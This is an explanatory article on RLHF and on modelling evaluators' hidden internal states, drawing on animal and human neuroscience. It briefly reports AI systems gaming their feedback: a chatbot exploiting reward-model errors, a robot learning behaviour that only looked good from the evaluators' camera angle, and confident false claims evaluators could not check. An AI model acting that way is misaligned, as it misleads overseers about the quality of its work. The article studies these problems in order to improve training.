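# Internal states of human evaluators: the neuroscience behind them and their use in modelling feedback for AI training

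## How human feedback trains an AI system, and what it assumes about the evaluator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a rule for it, as with a helpful answer from a chatbot or a backflip by a simulated robot. The people who supply the judgements are called evaluators, and for the best-known chatbots they are mostly paid workers.

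Evaluators get tired, cheer up and lose patience. Neuroscientists call these conditions internal states. They are partly hidden, change over time, and alter how a person or animal perceives, judges and acts. The standard mathematical model in RLHF represents the evaluator as a fixed scoring function plus random noise, with no term for internal states. Some researchers have proposed adding a hidden, changing state to that function. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the standard model assumes.

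### From clicks to a trained chatbot

Suppose a company is training a chatbot, and an evaluator sees a message from a user asking why their bread didn't rise. The evaluator also sees two answers. One names dead yeast as the likely cause and explains how to test for it. The other gives a long history of baking before it gets to the yeast. The evaluator clicks on the shorter one, and the next question comes up.

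*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes what happens around that click in three steps. The company starts with a language model already trained to answer questions by imitating good sample answers. It then collects many comparisons like the one about bread and fits a reward model to them. This is a function (usually itself a modified language model) that takes a question and an answer and outputs one number. Finally, the chatbot produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose approach later systems followed, the reward model's data covered 33,000 questions and the last step used 31,000.

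In this basic recipe, the reward model replaces the evaluator in the last step. If a temporary state affected the evaluator's choices, the reward model may have learned that effect, and the chatbot will then be trained to satisfy it long after the evaluator has finished work.

The last step needs a brake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: a chatbot that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. If evaluators tended to click on confident answers, for instance, the score may reward confidence where nobody meant it to. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

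$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer, *r* the reward model's score, π the chatbot in training and π_ref the chatbot as it was at the start. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the weight of this penalty. A large β keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. The penalty limits how far the optimiser can exploit errors in the score, but it doesn't correct them.

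RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and use judgements from AI systems alongside human ones. According to Lambert, RLHF is mainly useful for teaching style and preferences that are hard to quantify. An evaluator's mood probably affects those judgements more than it affects checking a sum.

### States, actions and kinds of feedback

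In reinforcement learning, a *state* is the situation the AI system is in, not a person's internal state. An *action* is what the system does next, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually by assigning a probability to each action in each state. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in one interaction. A *reward* is a number that scores an action taken in a state. The aim of training is to find a policy whose trajectories collect as much reward as possible on average.

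There are two ways to fit a chatbot into this scheme. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state, so a long answer is a trajectory of several hundred steps. In the usual practice, as Lambert describes it, the whole answer counts as a single action and gets a single score. This is simpler and often good enough, but it cannot represent how a reader changes over the course of the answer.

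Evaluators can respond to trajectories in several ways. *Cardinal feedback* is a judgement of one trajectory, such as a thumbs up or a thumbs down. *Dueling feedback* is a judgement of which of two trajectories is better, like the click on the bread answer. Some interfaces record more detail. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, although the researchers reduced each rating to better or worse before training the reward model. *Intermediate feedback* arrives during a trajectory and not only at its end, for example after each paragraph of an essay or each step of a proof. It can be cardinal or dueling.

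### Turning comparisons into scores

A click on one of two answers contains no number, so something has to connect clicks to scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, according to which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A leads by 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. A lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Under this model, the evaluator sometimes picks the worse answer, and does so more often the closer the two scores are.

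To fit the reward model, the algorithm works backwards from the recorded clicks, searching for the scores that make them as probable as possible. The loss for each click is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. This loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen answer 1 point below. In the second case, training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

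The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question changes no probability. If a good mood makes an evaluator like both answers better by the same amount, it does not affect a comparison between them, although it could turn a thumbs down into a thumbs up. Dueling feedback offers no protection, however, against a condition that changes what the evaluator cares about or how carefully they read.

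Using Bradley–Terry does not require believing that people have such scores in their heads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating it as a local approximation to a complex process, not as a claim that human values are literally scalar. That seems right, and it means critics need to show that evaluators' moods shift judgements far enough, and consistently enough, to change what the chatbot learns.

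### Three assumptions about the evaluator

The formula and the way developers use it rest on at least three assumptions that an internal state could break.

One assumption is that a single stable score lies behind all the judgements. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) states that each item has an inherent value that nobody can measure directly, and that judgements estimate it with noise. It attributes the noise to the subjective criteria people use, differences in how much weight they give each criterion, and difficulty perceiving small differences, but does not mention changes in the same person between morning and afternoon.

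Psychologists have long doubted that people have stable preferences. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) cite research by Lichtenstein and Slovic showing that people often construct a preference when asked for it, so their answer varies over time and with the method of asking. They note that fatigue, boredom, the order of the questions and earlier examples can also affect a judgement. However, much of the literature they draw on concerns recommender systems, and may not apply to paid evaluators comparing chatbot answers. Lambert still lists it as an open question how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences.

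The InstructGPT researchers found that their evaluators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after screening. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste between evaluators, and some may come from changes in an individual evaluator's condition, but the agreement rate can't be used to separate the two.

The next assumption is that rewards add up independently over the steps of a trajectory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed evaluators pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They gave every moment in a clip its own reward, summed the rewards for each clip, and put the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still builds a clip's score from step-by-step rewards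 before applying the same formula.

A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action, and *history-dependent* if it also depends on what came before. Under an additive Markovian reward, a joke in the chatbot's answer adds the same reward whether it follows a crisp explanation or four paragraphs of rambling, as long as the state doesn't record which came first. Real readers would probably be annoyed by the fourth paragraph, and the joke would annoy them more.

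Whether a reward counts as Markovian depends on what the modeller puts into the state. Christiano and colleagues let the reward in their Atari experiments depend on the last four observations, and noted that it could depend on the whole sequence. If the state is all the text so far, a reward can depend on every earlier word and still be formally Markovian. A reward model that scores complete answers already has this freedom. The additive assumption is therefore most restrictive in robotics, where rewards are given step by step, and much less so for chatbots. However, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length, and a learner that treats each history as a new situation needs an enormous amount of feedback unless similar histories are grouped together. The evaluator's internal state could provide a way to group them, since two different openings that leave the reader equally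 annoyed might be equivalent for everything that follows.

The fitting procedure also assumes that errors average out. It multiplies the probabilities of all the clicks together, which is correct only if, once the scores are fixed, an error on one comparison does not make an error on another more or less likely. Developers have adjusted the amount of noise but kept this assumption. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, regardless of the clips. (A lead of 1 then gives a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.73, and the probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the lead.) Others multiply the score difference by a *rationality coefficient*, which is high for a precise evaluator and close to zero for one who is guessing. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that fatigue might make this coefficient vary, but they describe finding a practical way to estimate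 it as an unsolved problem, since the estimate requires some questions whose true scores are already known.

Suppose a rested evaluator values a thorough answer 1 point above a quick one and picks it 73% of the time, but half of the comparisons are made when the evaluator is tired. If a tired evaluator clicks at random, the thorough answer wins 62% of all comparisons, and the reward model learns a lead of about 0.47, which is smaller but still favours the better answer. Now suppose instead that tiredness changes the evaluator's taste, so that the quick answer leads by 1 in the tired hours. The thorough answer then wins exactly half of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the two answers equally. Collecting ten times as much data would only make that estimate more precise. More data can make up for random errors, but errors that lean in one direction whenever the evaluator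 is in a certain state remain in the reward model.

### Where the state comes from, and who cannot see what

The chatbot's answer caused the reader's annoyance, whereas the evaluator was already tired before the answer appeared. Both internal states alter judgements, but they call for quite different treatment.

Kausik and colleagues, whose formal model adds a hidden evaluator state to RLHF, have in mind states that the text itself causes. Their examples are a reader's emotional reaction to a text (happy, frustrated, amused) and a reader's growing or fading confidence that the text is heading towards a coherent response. Because the text is on record, a learning algorithm can in principle work out from the words when frustration is likely to set in. It should do so, because frustration at a rambling answer is information about the answer, and users want a chatbot that avoids causing it.

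The answer under review doesn't show whether the evaluator is fresh or has been working for four hours. To detect tiredness, the developer needs data from outside the trajectory, such as the time of day, the length of the session or the speed of the clicks. In most cases the developer will also want to remove the influence of tiredness on the ratings, since the chatbot's users did not ask for answers that suit a tired contractor. Long sessions are a realistic concern. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, at three to five seconds each, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time.

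The distinction between the two kinds is not always clear. An evaluator who has just read ten rambling answers may be irritable when the eleventh appears. For an algorithm that processes one answer at a time, that irritation is something the evaluator brought along, but an algorithm with access to the whole session could trace it to the earlier answers.

People also confuse evaluators whose internal state is hidden with evaluators who cannot see everything they need to judge. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system learned behaviour that looked good only from the camera angle available to the evaluators. The evaluators' condition had not changed, and they judged consistently and in good faith, but they could not see enough of the environment. Similarly, a chatbot may confidently assert a false fact to an evaluator who has no means of checking it. A second camera or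 a search engine would help in these cases, but would not help an evaluator whose judgement is affected by tiredness.

In the setting Kausik and colleagues study, the learning algorithm can observe everything except the evaluator's internal state, including every token of the text. An older theory in reinforcement learning deals with partial observability, where the learner cannot fully observe the environment itself. Its results do not carry over directly because they require the hidden state at each step to depend only on the step before, whereas a reader's frustration may depend on everything they have read so far.

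## What neuroscience means by an internal state, and how one is inferred

Kausik and colleagues take the idea of a hidden evaluator state in their model from neuroscience, where most of the evidence on such states comes from worms, flies, fish and mice. *The Emergence and Influence of Internal States* (Flavell, Gogolla and colleagues, 2022), the review they cite, describes internal states as "partially hidden variables" and includes hunger, fear, arousal and aggression among them. Researchers cannot observe hunger itself, but they can infer it from how long a mouse has gone without food, its hormones, its eagerness to eat or the activity of its neurons.

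In their usage, each state must be able to change independently of the others, and an animal can be in several at once, such as a mouse that is both hungry and afraid. A single movement is not a state, although a long-lasting pattern of movements may be.

### Five common properties

Flavell and colleagues list five properties that internal states often have. Three of them appear in a classic fear experiment, in which a rat hears a tone and then gets an electric shock to its feet. After training, it freezes when it hears the tone alone. The freezing can continue well after the tone stops, which is *persistence*. Stronger shocks produce more freezing, which is *scalability*. The rat also freezes at similar sounds, which is *generalizability*.

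*Pleiotropy* means that one state changes many things at once. Experiments on hunger show this. Researchers can activate a small group of cells, the AGRP neurons, in a mouse's hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that regulates basic needs. The mouse then eats if there is food, pays more attention to the sight and smell of food, becomes less fearful and aggressive, and responds less to pain from inflammation. *Valence* is the positive or negative feeling that goes with a state. Activating the AGRP neurons has negative valence because it puts the mouse in an unpleasant condition that drives it to eat.

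When a sound frightens a rat, the fear persists and changes how the rat responds to the next sound. If annoyance works the same way in people, its persistence and generalizability would explain why an evaluator who has read ten rambling answers is irritable when reading the eleventh.

None of the five properties is a strict requirement, and researchers disagree even about fear. Some distinguish it from anxiety, others think both belong to one larger defensive state, and some doubt that fear can be studied in animals at all. Kanwal, Coddington and colleagues (2021), in *Internal State*, call the usual definition "fluid and ill-defined". They propose a definition based in the body, in which internal state is the set of cellular, metabolic and system-wide activities that change how body and brain represent and exchange sensory information. They describe body and brain as a loop that no single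 part controls.

For someone modelling evaluators, much of this dispute is about names. They need to identify a condition that lasts for a while and changes how an evaluator responds to the same material, whether or not "boredom" is the right word for it. The distinctions matter when a developer wants to treat two conditions, such as frustration and tiredness, differently.

### How a brain produces and sustains a state

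Activating a few neurons briefly can put an animal into a state that long outlasts the activation. In the cases Flavell and colleagues review, these neurons connect to several brain regions, and different connections produce different parts of the state. AGRP neurons in the hypothalamus, for example, drive eating through some of their connections and suppress fear and aggression through another. Stimulating cells in VMHvl, a different part of the hypothalamus, makes mice attack. However, artificial stimulation may not resemble the cells' natural activity. The activity of many neurons also tracks a state, but activating them does not necessarily produce it.

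Neuromodulation is the mechanism that recurs most often across species. A *neuromodulator*, such as serotonin, dopamine or noradrenaline, is a chemical that changes how readily neurons respond to their other inputs. The neurons that release a neuromodulator typically form small groups that collect signals from many sources and send their output to much of the brain, so they are well placed to change many behaviours together. Neuromodulators also act slowly. They can remain between cells for many seconds, and they set off chemical reactions inside the receiving cells that continue after the neuromodulator has gone. In freely moving flies and mice, researchers have measured such reactions lasting from tens of seconds to minutes.

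An experiment on zebrafish shows how an internal state can build up over time. Each failed attempt to swim releases noradrenaline, which raises the calcium level in glia, the brain's supporting cells. The calcium accumulates over repeated failures until the fish becomes passive. The fish's state therefore depends on past events, as a reader's patience might.

Neurons that excite one another in a loop can also keep a state going. In male fruit flies, activating a group of neurons called P1 increases courtship and aggression for several minutes. The P1 neurons soon quieten, but the pCD neurons, further along the circuit, stay active. When researchers briefly silenced the pCD neurons, the neurons' activity did not fully recover, which suggests that it had been sustaining itself. It is still unclear when animals rely on loops, neuromodulators or both.

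Flavell and colleagues consider it an oversimplification to match each internal state to its own chemical. The signalling molecule Tac2, for example, contributes both to the effects of long social isolation in mice and to fear after a shock. Several neuromodulators also act on the same cells, and their combined effect is hard to predict from their individual effects. Even with access to an evaluator's brain chemistry, a developer probably couldn't identify frustration by measuring one substance.

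A state can also change activity across most of the brain. In a 2019 experiment that the review describes, researchers recorded from dozens of brain regions while mice worked for water. Thirst changed activity in many of them, both in response to signals and between them, and a few dimensions were enough to describe the change. When the researchers then activated neurons that normally detect dehydration, the thirsty pattern returned in several regions but not all. It is still not known whether animals need such brain-wide activity to behave thirstily or whether it is a by-product of dense connections.

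### States as positions along a line

More recent work on mice describes mathematically how a group of neurons could hold a state. The activity of several hundred neurons can be represented as one point in a space with a coordinate for each neuron. The point moves as the neurons fire more or less. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, compares this space to a landscape and the point to a ball rolling over it.

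A *line attractor* is like a long trough with a level floor. The ball rolls quickly down the sides, then stays wherever it is on the floor. This could account for both scalability and persistence, because the ball's position along the trough can represent how intense the state is, and the ball stays there after whatever caused the state has ended.

Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, found a pattern of this kind in VMHvl, the region where stimulation triggers attacks. They fitted a model of changing activity to recordings from mice during social encounters. Activity along one direction had a time constant of more than 50 seconds, which is the time it would take to fall to 37% of its starting level without further input. Because activity does decay slowly, the trough's floor must slope slightly, so they call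 the attractor approximate. The further activity had moved along this direction, the more the encounter had escalated. Differences in aggressiveness between mice also correlated with properties of the attractor. A neighbouring region involved in mating had no such trough, and its activity rotated instead.

A trough in a fitted model could be a feature of the model and not of the brain. To test this, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues looked for the same dynamics in mice that watched a fight with their heads held still, as they report in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. They found them, and could then identify and manipulate the neurons that contribute to the attractor. In a 2025 overview, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, Nair, Vinograd and colleagues propose that approximate line attractors may encode the intensity and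 duration of affective internal states more generally, and that these states may contribute to emotional feelings in humans. The evidence is from mice, and they leave open how cells and circuits build the attractor.

### Inferring a hidden state from choices

Developers have a series of judgements from their evaluators, but no recordings of their neurons. Many animal researchers also infer internal states from judgements alone. For example, a mouse that has to report whether a striped pattern is on the left or the right of a screen sometimes gets an easy trial wrong. These errors could be scattered at random through the session, or come in runs while the mouse is paying little attention.

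A *hidden Markov model* can represent such runs. It assumes that on each trial *t* the animal is in one of a fixed number of states, $z_t$, and that it moves between them with fixed probabilities:

$$P(z_t=k\mid z_{t-1}=j)=A_{jk}$$

$A_{jk}$ is the probability of being in state *k* now, given state *j* on the previous trial. "Markov" means that earlier trials have no further influence on the next state, and "hidden" means that the researcher sees only the choices.

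Each state also needs a rule for choosing. In the GLM-HMM, this rule is a *generalized linear model* (GLM), which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(y_t=1\mid x_t,z_t=k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w_k\cdot x_t}}$$

Here $y_t=1$ means the animal chose "right", $x_t$ contains the inputs (such as the strength of the pattern and the animal's previous choice), and $w_k$ contains the weights in state *k*. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same logistic function. If the input were the score difference between two answers, the weight would be a rationality coefficient with a separate value for each state.

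Take a single input, a pattern of strength 1 on the right, and two states. The weight is 4 when the mouse is engaged and 0.5 when it is disengaged. The engaged mouse is correct with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 0.98, and the disengaged mouse with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 0.62. Now suppose the researcher thinks the two states equally likely and then sees an error. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the mouse was engaged becomes

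$$\frac{0.018}{0.018+0.378}\approx 0.05$$

A correct choice would have raised it only from 0.50 to 0.61, because a disengaged mouse is usually right too.

States also persist across trials. If the probability of staying in a state from one trial to the next is 0.95, an average visit lasts $1/(1-0.95)=20$ trials. With that value for both states, it takes four correct choices in a row after the error to bring the probability of engagement back to about 0.50. An algorithm therefore needs each individual's choices in order, and this information is lost when a data set mixes up the comparisons of many evaluators.

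The researcher doesn't know the weights or the transition probabilities either. The usual fitting method, expectation maximisation, starts from a guess. It then repeatedly computes how probable each state was on every trial, given the choices before and after, and adjusts the weights and transition probabilities to fit those estimates better. To choose the number of states, researchers fit models with different numbers of states and compare how well they predict data left out of the fitting. Researchers then inspect the weights and give the states names such as "engaged".

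Animal researchers have a large advantage over developers because they choose the stimulus and therefore know its strength. This lets them avoid the obstacle that Kaufmann and colleagues describe for estimating an evaluator's rationality coefficient.

### Mice and people who switch strategies

The best-known application is *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022). It analysed the choices of 37 trained mice that turned a wheel to report which side a striped pattern was on and got water when they were right. It used the first 90 trials of each session, when the pattern was equally likely to appear on either side. The inputs were the pattern's side and contrast, the previous choice, the previous pattern's side, and a constant representing a general preference for one side.

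The standard model of errors on easy trials assumes *lapses*, in which the animal ignores the stimulus with a fixed probability on every trial, whatever happened on the trial before. This model is a special case of the GLM-HMM, and a three-state GLM-HMM predicted the choices of all 37 mice better than it did. In the engaged state, the stimulus determined most choices. In the other two states, mice favoured the left in one and the right in the other. One example mouse was correct on 90% of trials when engaged and about 60% in either biased state.

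The median engaged period lasted 24 trials and the median biased periods lasted 12 or 13, whereas an average lapse would last 1.25 trials under the lapse model with a lapse rate of 20%. The median mouse was engaged 69% of the time, and 83% of sessions contained at least one switch. Ashwood and colleagues show that the lapse model and a three-state model can produce the same curve relating stimulus strength to average choices, so a researcher who looks only at averages cannot tell the two models apart. A developer who looks only at an evaluator's overall accuracy would have the same problem.

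The three-state model predicted choices modestly better than the alternatives. Its accuracy was on average 4.2% higher than that of a single-state model, which was right 78% of the time, and 2.8% higher than that of the lapse model.

In a second task, mice judged whether a light flashed faster or slower than 12 times a second. Here the researchers settled on four states, adding one in which mice tended to repeat a choice that had just earned a reward. These mice typically started in a biased state and took more than 50 trials to warm up. Ashwood and colleagues found no consistent signs that the mice were tired or had drunk enough by the end of sessions, and suggest that the sessions may have been too short.

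They also analysed 27 people who judged which of two clouds of moving dots moved more coherently. For 24 of them, a model with two or three states outperformed the lapse model. Two states fitted most people, who were fairly engaged in both rather than attentive in one and inattentive in the other. These people leaned towards answering "more" in one state and "less" in the other, and switched between states a median of six times per session.

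In the human data, the two-state model outperformed the lapse model by 0.013 bits per trial, which makes a run of 500 choices about 90 times more probable under the two-state model. The difference was 0.025 bits in the second mouse task and 0.09 bits for the example mouse in the first. *A GLM-HMM deep dive* (2024), a post on the website of Anne Urai, one of the study's co-authors, points out that the study included only one human data set. This is weak evidence about evaluators. It suggests that people's response habits shift during a dull task, but the people were judging dots, and accounting for the shifts only slightly improved predictions of their choices.

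### Checking the states against faces and pupils

A state inferred from choices alone might be only a convenient summary of those choices. Researchers can test this by checking whether the state correlates with data the model did not use, such as response times. In the wheel-turning task, response times differed between engaged and biased states in all 37 mice, and the most extreme times occurred in the biased states.

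In *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2024) filmed 13 mice as they classified sounds or images by licking left or right. They counted a failure to respond as a third option, and found three to five states per mouse. All the mice had an accurate state and a disengaged state in which they mostly did not respond. A mouse was most likely to be in the accurate state when its pupils, which reflect arousal, were of intermediate size, and more likely to be disengaged when they were very small or very large. A classifier using pupil size and movement could tell accurate from disengaged periods 88% of the time.

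A study of facial expressions went further by starting from the body. Tlaie, Abd El Hay and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring internal states across mice and monkeys using facial features*, put seven mice and two macaques in a virtual meadow, where they had to approach a spiky leaf and avoid a round one. Cameras recorded features such as the position of the eyebrows, nose and ears. The researchers averaged these over the quarter of a second before the leaves appeared, and used them to predict the reaction time:

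$$RT_t=W_{z_t}\cdot x_t+\xi_{z_t}$$

In this equation, $x_t$ lists the facial features, $W_{z_t}$ holds the weights for the current hidden state, and $\xi_{z_t}$ is random noise. Because the weights depend on the state, the same facial expression can go with a fast reaction in one state and a slow one in another.

With only one state, the predictions were worse than guessing. The researchers chose three states for the mice and four for the monkeys, and the models explained about 80% of the variation in reaction times in cross-validation. The states also helped to predict whether an animal would succeed, although the models had been fitted only to reaction times. Removing the measures of pupil size, a known sign of arousal, made no difference.

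This is relevant to evaluators because the animal's face was recorded before there was anything to judge, so the state was already present and cannot have been a reaction to the leaves on that trial. A developer could in principle do something similar with a webcam, but the evidence comes from nine animals, and evaluators might reasonably object to being filmed.

### What makes a state change

In the basic GLM-HMM, switches happen at fixed rates for no stated reason. Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025), in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, let the probability of a switch depend on recent events:

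$$P(z_t=j\mid z_{t-1}=i,x_t)\propto \exp(B_{ij}+w_j\cdot x_t)$$

$B_{ij}$ is a baseline for moving from state *i* to state *j*. The inputs $x_t$ now describe recent choices, stimuli and rewards, and $w_j$ determines how they affect the chance of entering state *j*.

They applied this to 37 mice in the same wheel-turning task, but included the later part of each session, when the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time and the favoured side changed without warning. Four states described the behaviour well. Two were engaged and two were disengaged, and each pair had one state that leaned left and one that leaned right. Past choices and stimuli predicted switches between left and right, while past rewards predicted switches between engagement and disengagement. Mice that had recently earned more water were more likely to disengage, and Mohammadi and colleagues suggest this was because they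 were no longer thirsty.

A disengaged mouse could still do well in this task by choosing the side where the pattern usually appeared. Similarly, an evaluator who has stopped reading carefully may keep a respectable agreement rate by always choosing the longer answer, if longer answers usually win.

Reward had the opposite effect in monkeys. In *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, Priestley, Chiew and colleagues (2025) showed four macaques a series of offers that differed in the size of the reward and the chance of getting it. A monkey could pursue an offer, which meant a short wait, or let it pass. The average chance of a reward was 80% in rich periods and 55% in poor periods.

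The researchers fitted a GLM-HMM in which only the general tendency to accept offers changed between states. Two states were enough to describe each monkey's choices. When rewards had been plentiful, the monkeys were more likely to be in the high-motivation state, where they accepted more offers of the same value, reacted faster and had larger pupils. Tiredness, time on the task and having had enough reward did not explain the states.

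The dorsal raphe nucleus is a small part of the brainstem and a major source of serotonin. In this study's brain scans, it was the only neuromodulatory nucleus whose activity varied with changes of state, specifically from high to low motivation. Disrupting it with ultrasound made the monkeys less sensitive to how rich the environment was and disturbed their changes of state. Disrupting a related region did not have this effect. These results are much better evidence for a real biological state than a good statistical fit, and they agree with the role of neuromodulators in smaller animals.

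The two studies are compatible, since a mouse can become sated with water while a monkey learns that offers are worth pursuing. But together they make it risky to assume that an event, such as a series of good answers, will always push an evaluator's state in the same direction.

### Do animals switch or drift?

A hidden Markov model can only produce discrete states. If a mouse's engagement rose and fell smoothly, the model would still divide it into separate states, and researchers could label some of them "engaged". Tlaie and colleagues found that one state usually had a probability near 1, but this doesn't show that the states are discrete, because the probabilities are calculated on the assumption that the animal is in exactly one state at a time.

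Ashwood and colleagues tested the objection by fitting a rival model, PsyTrack, which uses the same logistic rule but has weights that drift by small random steps from trial to trial. The GLM-HMM predicted held-out choices substantially better for all 37 mice. The researchers also compared the models on simulated data. The GLM-HMM did better when the data came from discrete states, as expected, and the two models did about equally well when the data came from gradually changing weights.

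If the real mice had changed in that gradual way, the two models should have performed similarly, but they didn't. This is fairly good evidence that something in the mice changes abruptly. However, PsyTrack did not outperform the GLM-HMM even on smooth data, so it may be a weak model of gradual change. A better gradual model, or one combining drift with occasional jumps, might match or outperform the GLM-HMM.

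Priestley and colleagues also reply that the monkeys' rate of accepting offers changed abruptly at the switches. This is less convincing than it sounds, because they located the switches from the same choices. An algorithm tends to place a boundary where behaviour happens to change, and averaging around many boundaries makes the change look sharper than it was.

*Diurnal rhythms of choice*, a study of rats, compares the GLM-HMM with a model that replaces its choice rule with a drift-diffusion process, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary. In every rat, the two models' states overlapped more than chance would predict, so the states do not depend on one particular choice rule. However, both models assume switching between states, so their agreement cannot show that the switching is real.

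Some of the evidence points to a mixture of discrete and continuous states. Hulsey and colleagues saw mostly abrupt changes, but also slower ones, and on 13% of trials no state reached a probability of 0.8. In the study by Ashwood and colleagues, adding a fourth and fifth state slightly improved the predictions. The fourth mainly divided the engaged state into two versions with slightly different biases. The researchers kept three states because they were easier to interpret, so the number of states is partly a matter of convenience. The line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus, if it is real, represents aggression on a continuous scale.

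Whether behaviour changes gradually or in discrete switches may also depend on experience. Mohammadi and colleagues regard the two kinds of model as complementary, with gradual models suited to animals still learning a task and discrete models to animals that have mastered it. Likewise, the behaviour of new evaluators still learning the instructions might change gradually, while experienced evaluators might switch between discrete states. We can't yet tell from the human data, because Ashwood and colleagues report the comparison with PsyTrack for their mice but not for the 27 people.

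## How mood, fatigue and ongoing brain activity change people's judgements

The human evidence so far comes from 27 people judging moving dots, a task in which every trial has a right answer. Evaluators who compare chatbot answers mostly judge how good something is, a kind of judgement neuroscientists have studied with gambles, slot machines and paintings. Their experiments test whether a person's mood, tiredness or brain activity can change how much they value an unrelated item. Some also measure the size of the change, which matters because a reward model can tolerate small random errors.

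### How recent events add up to a mood

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 26 people who made 150 choices between a sure sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the participants used a slider to answer "How happy are you right now?" On average, their money grew from £20 to about £28.50, but they ended no happier than they began.

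The researchers explained the ratings with this equation:

$$\text{Happiness}_t=w_0+w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}CR_j+w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}EV_j+w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}RPE_j$$

Here *t* is the current trial and *j* runs over all the trials so far. $w_0$ is the person's baseline happiness. $CR_j$ is the certain reward, if the person took the sure sum on trial *j*. If they gambled, $EV_j$ is the gamble's expected value (its average payoff), and $RPE_j$ is the *reward prediction error*, the actual payoff minus that average. The terms for the option they didn't choose are zero. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how strongly each kind of event affects happiness. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and an event's influence is multiplied by it with each new trial.

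A person with $w_2=3$ and $w_3=6$ (numbers chosen for illustration) accepts a gamble with equal chances of £2 and nothing, so the expected value is £1. Winning pays £1 more than expected, so happiness rises by 3 + 6 = 9 points. Losing pays £1 less than expected, so happiness changes by 3 − 6 = −3 points. If γ is 0.6, the 9-point rise from a win shrinks to about 1.9 points three trials later.

In the real data γ averaged 0.61, so a reward from five trials ago had 8% of the influence of one just received. Prediction errors had larger weights than expected values. People's happiness therefore depended mainly on whether things had recently gone better than expected, and hardly at all on their total earnings. When the researchers fitted the equation to each person separately, it explained an average of 47% of the variation in that person's ratings. With the average weights from the scanner experiment,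 it explained more than 23% for the median person in each of three further experiments.

This result has held up well. In one further experiment, a phone game with 18,420 players, Rutledge and colleagues divided the players into 92 groups and found that all three weights were positive in every group. Another team later preregistered a replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, by publishing their plan before collecting data. FORRT, whose online atlas tracks replications, lists it as successful and the original results as "mostly confirmed".

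The equation is attractive for modelling evaluators because it computes a hidden state from visible events. However, the events that matter seem to vary with the task. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people chose repeatedly between two cars in a game where the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Their happiness followed surprises about whether a car won, which helped them learn which car to pick, and not surprises about the number of points. In a quiz experiment by another team, described below, the best model of mood needed only the feedback on each answer, with no term for expectations. All these models contain a fading sum of recent events, but researchers have had to work out what goes into the sum for each task. An evaluator doesn't win money from a chatbot's answer as a player does from a gamble, so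 a developer would first have to find out what counts as a pleasant surprise.

In the newest test of such models, *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026), 163 people did mood-changing tasks twice, two weeks apart. Two of the models' parameters, baseline mood and sensitivity to feedback, were reasonably stable between sessions. This suggests that a developer could learn something lasting about an individual evaluator if the evaluator is willing to rate their mood often.

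### From mood to judgement

So far the equation predicts only how people say they feel. Mood matters for training data if it also changes how people value the next thing they see.

*Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability* (Eldar and Niv, 2015) reports an experiment in which 56 people played slot machines for 25-cent prizes. Between games, each person spun a wheel of fortune and either won or lost $7. They then played new machines, and finally chose between earlier and later machines that had paid out about equally often. Among people whose answers to a personality questionnaire indicated unstable moods, those who had won on the wheel preferred the machines they played after the spin, and those who had lost preferred the earlier ones. People with stable moods showed no such bias.

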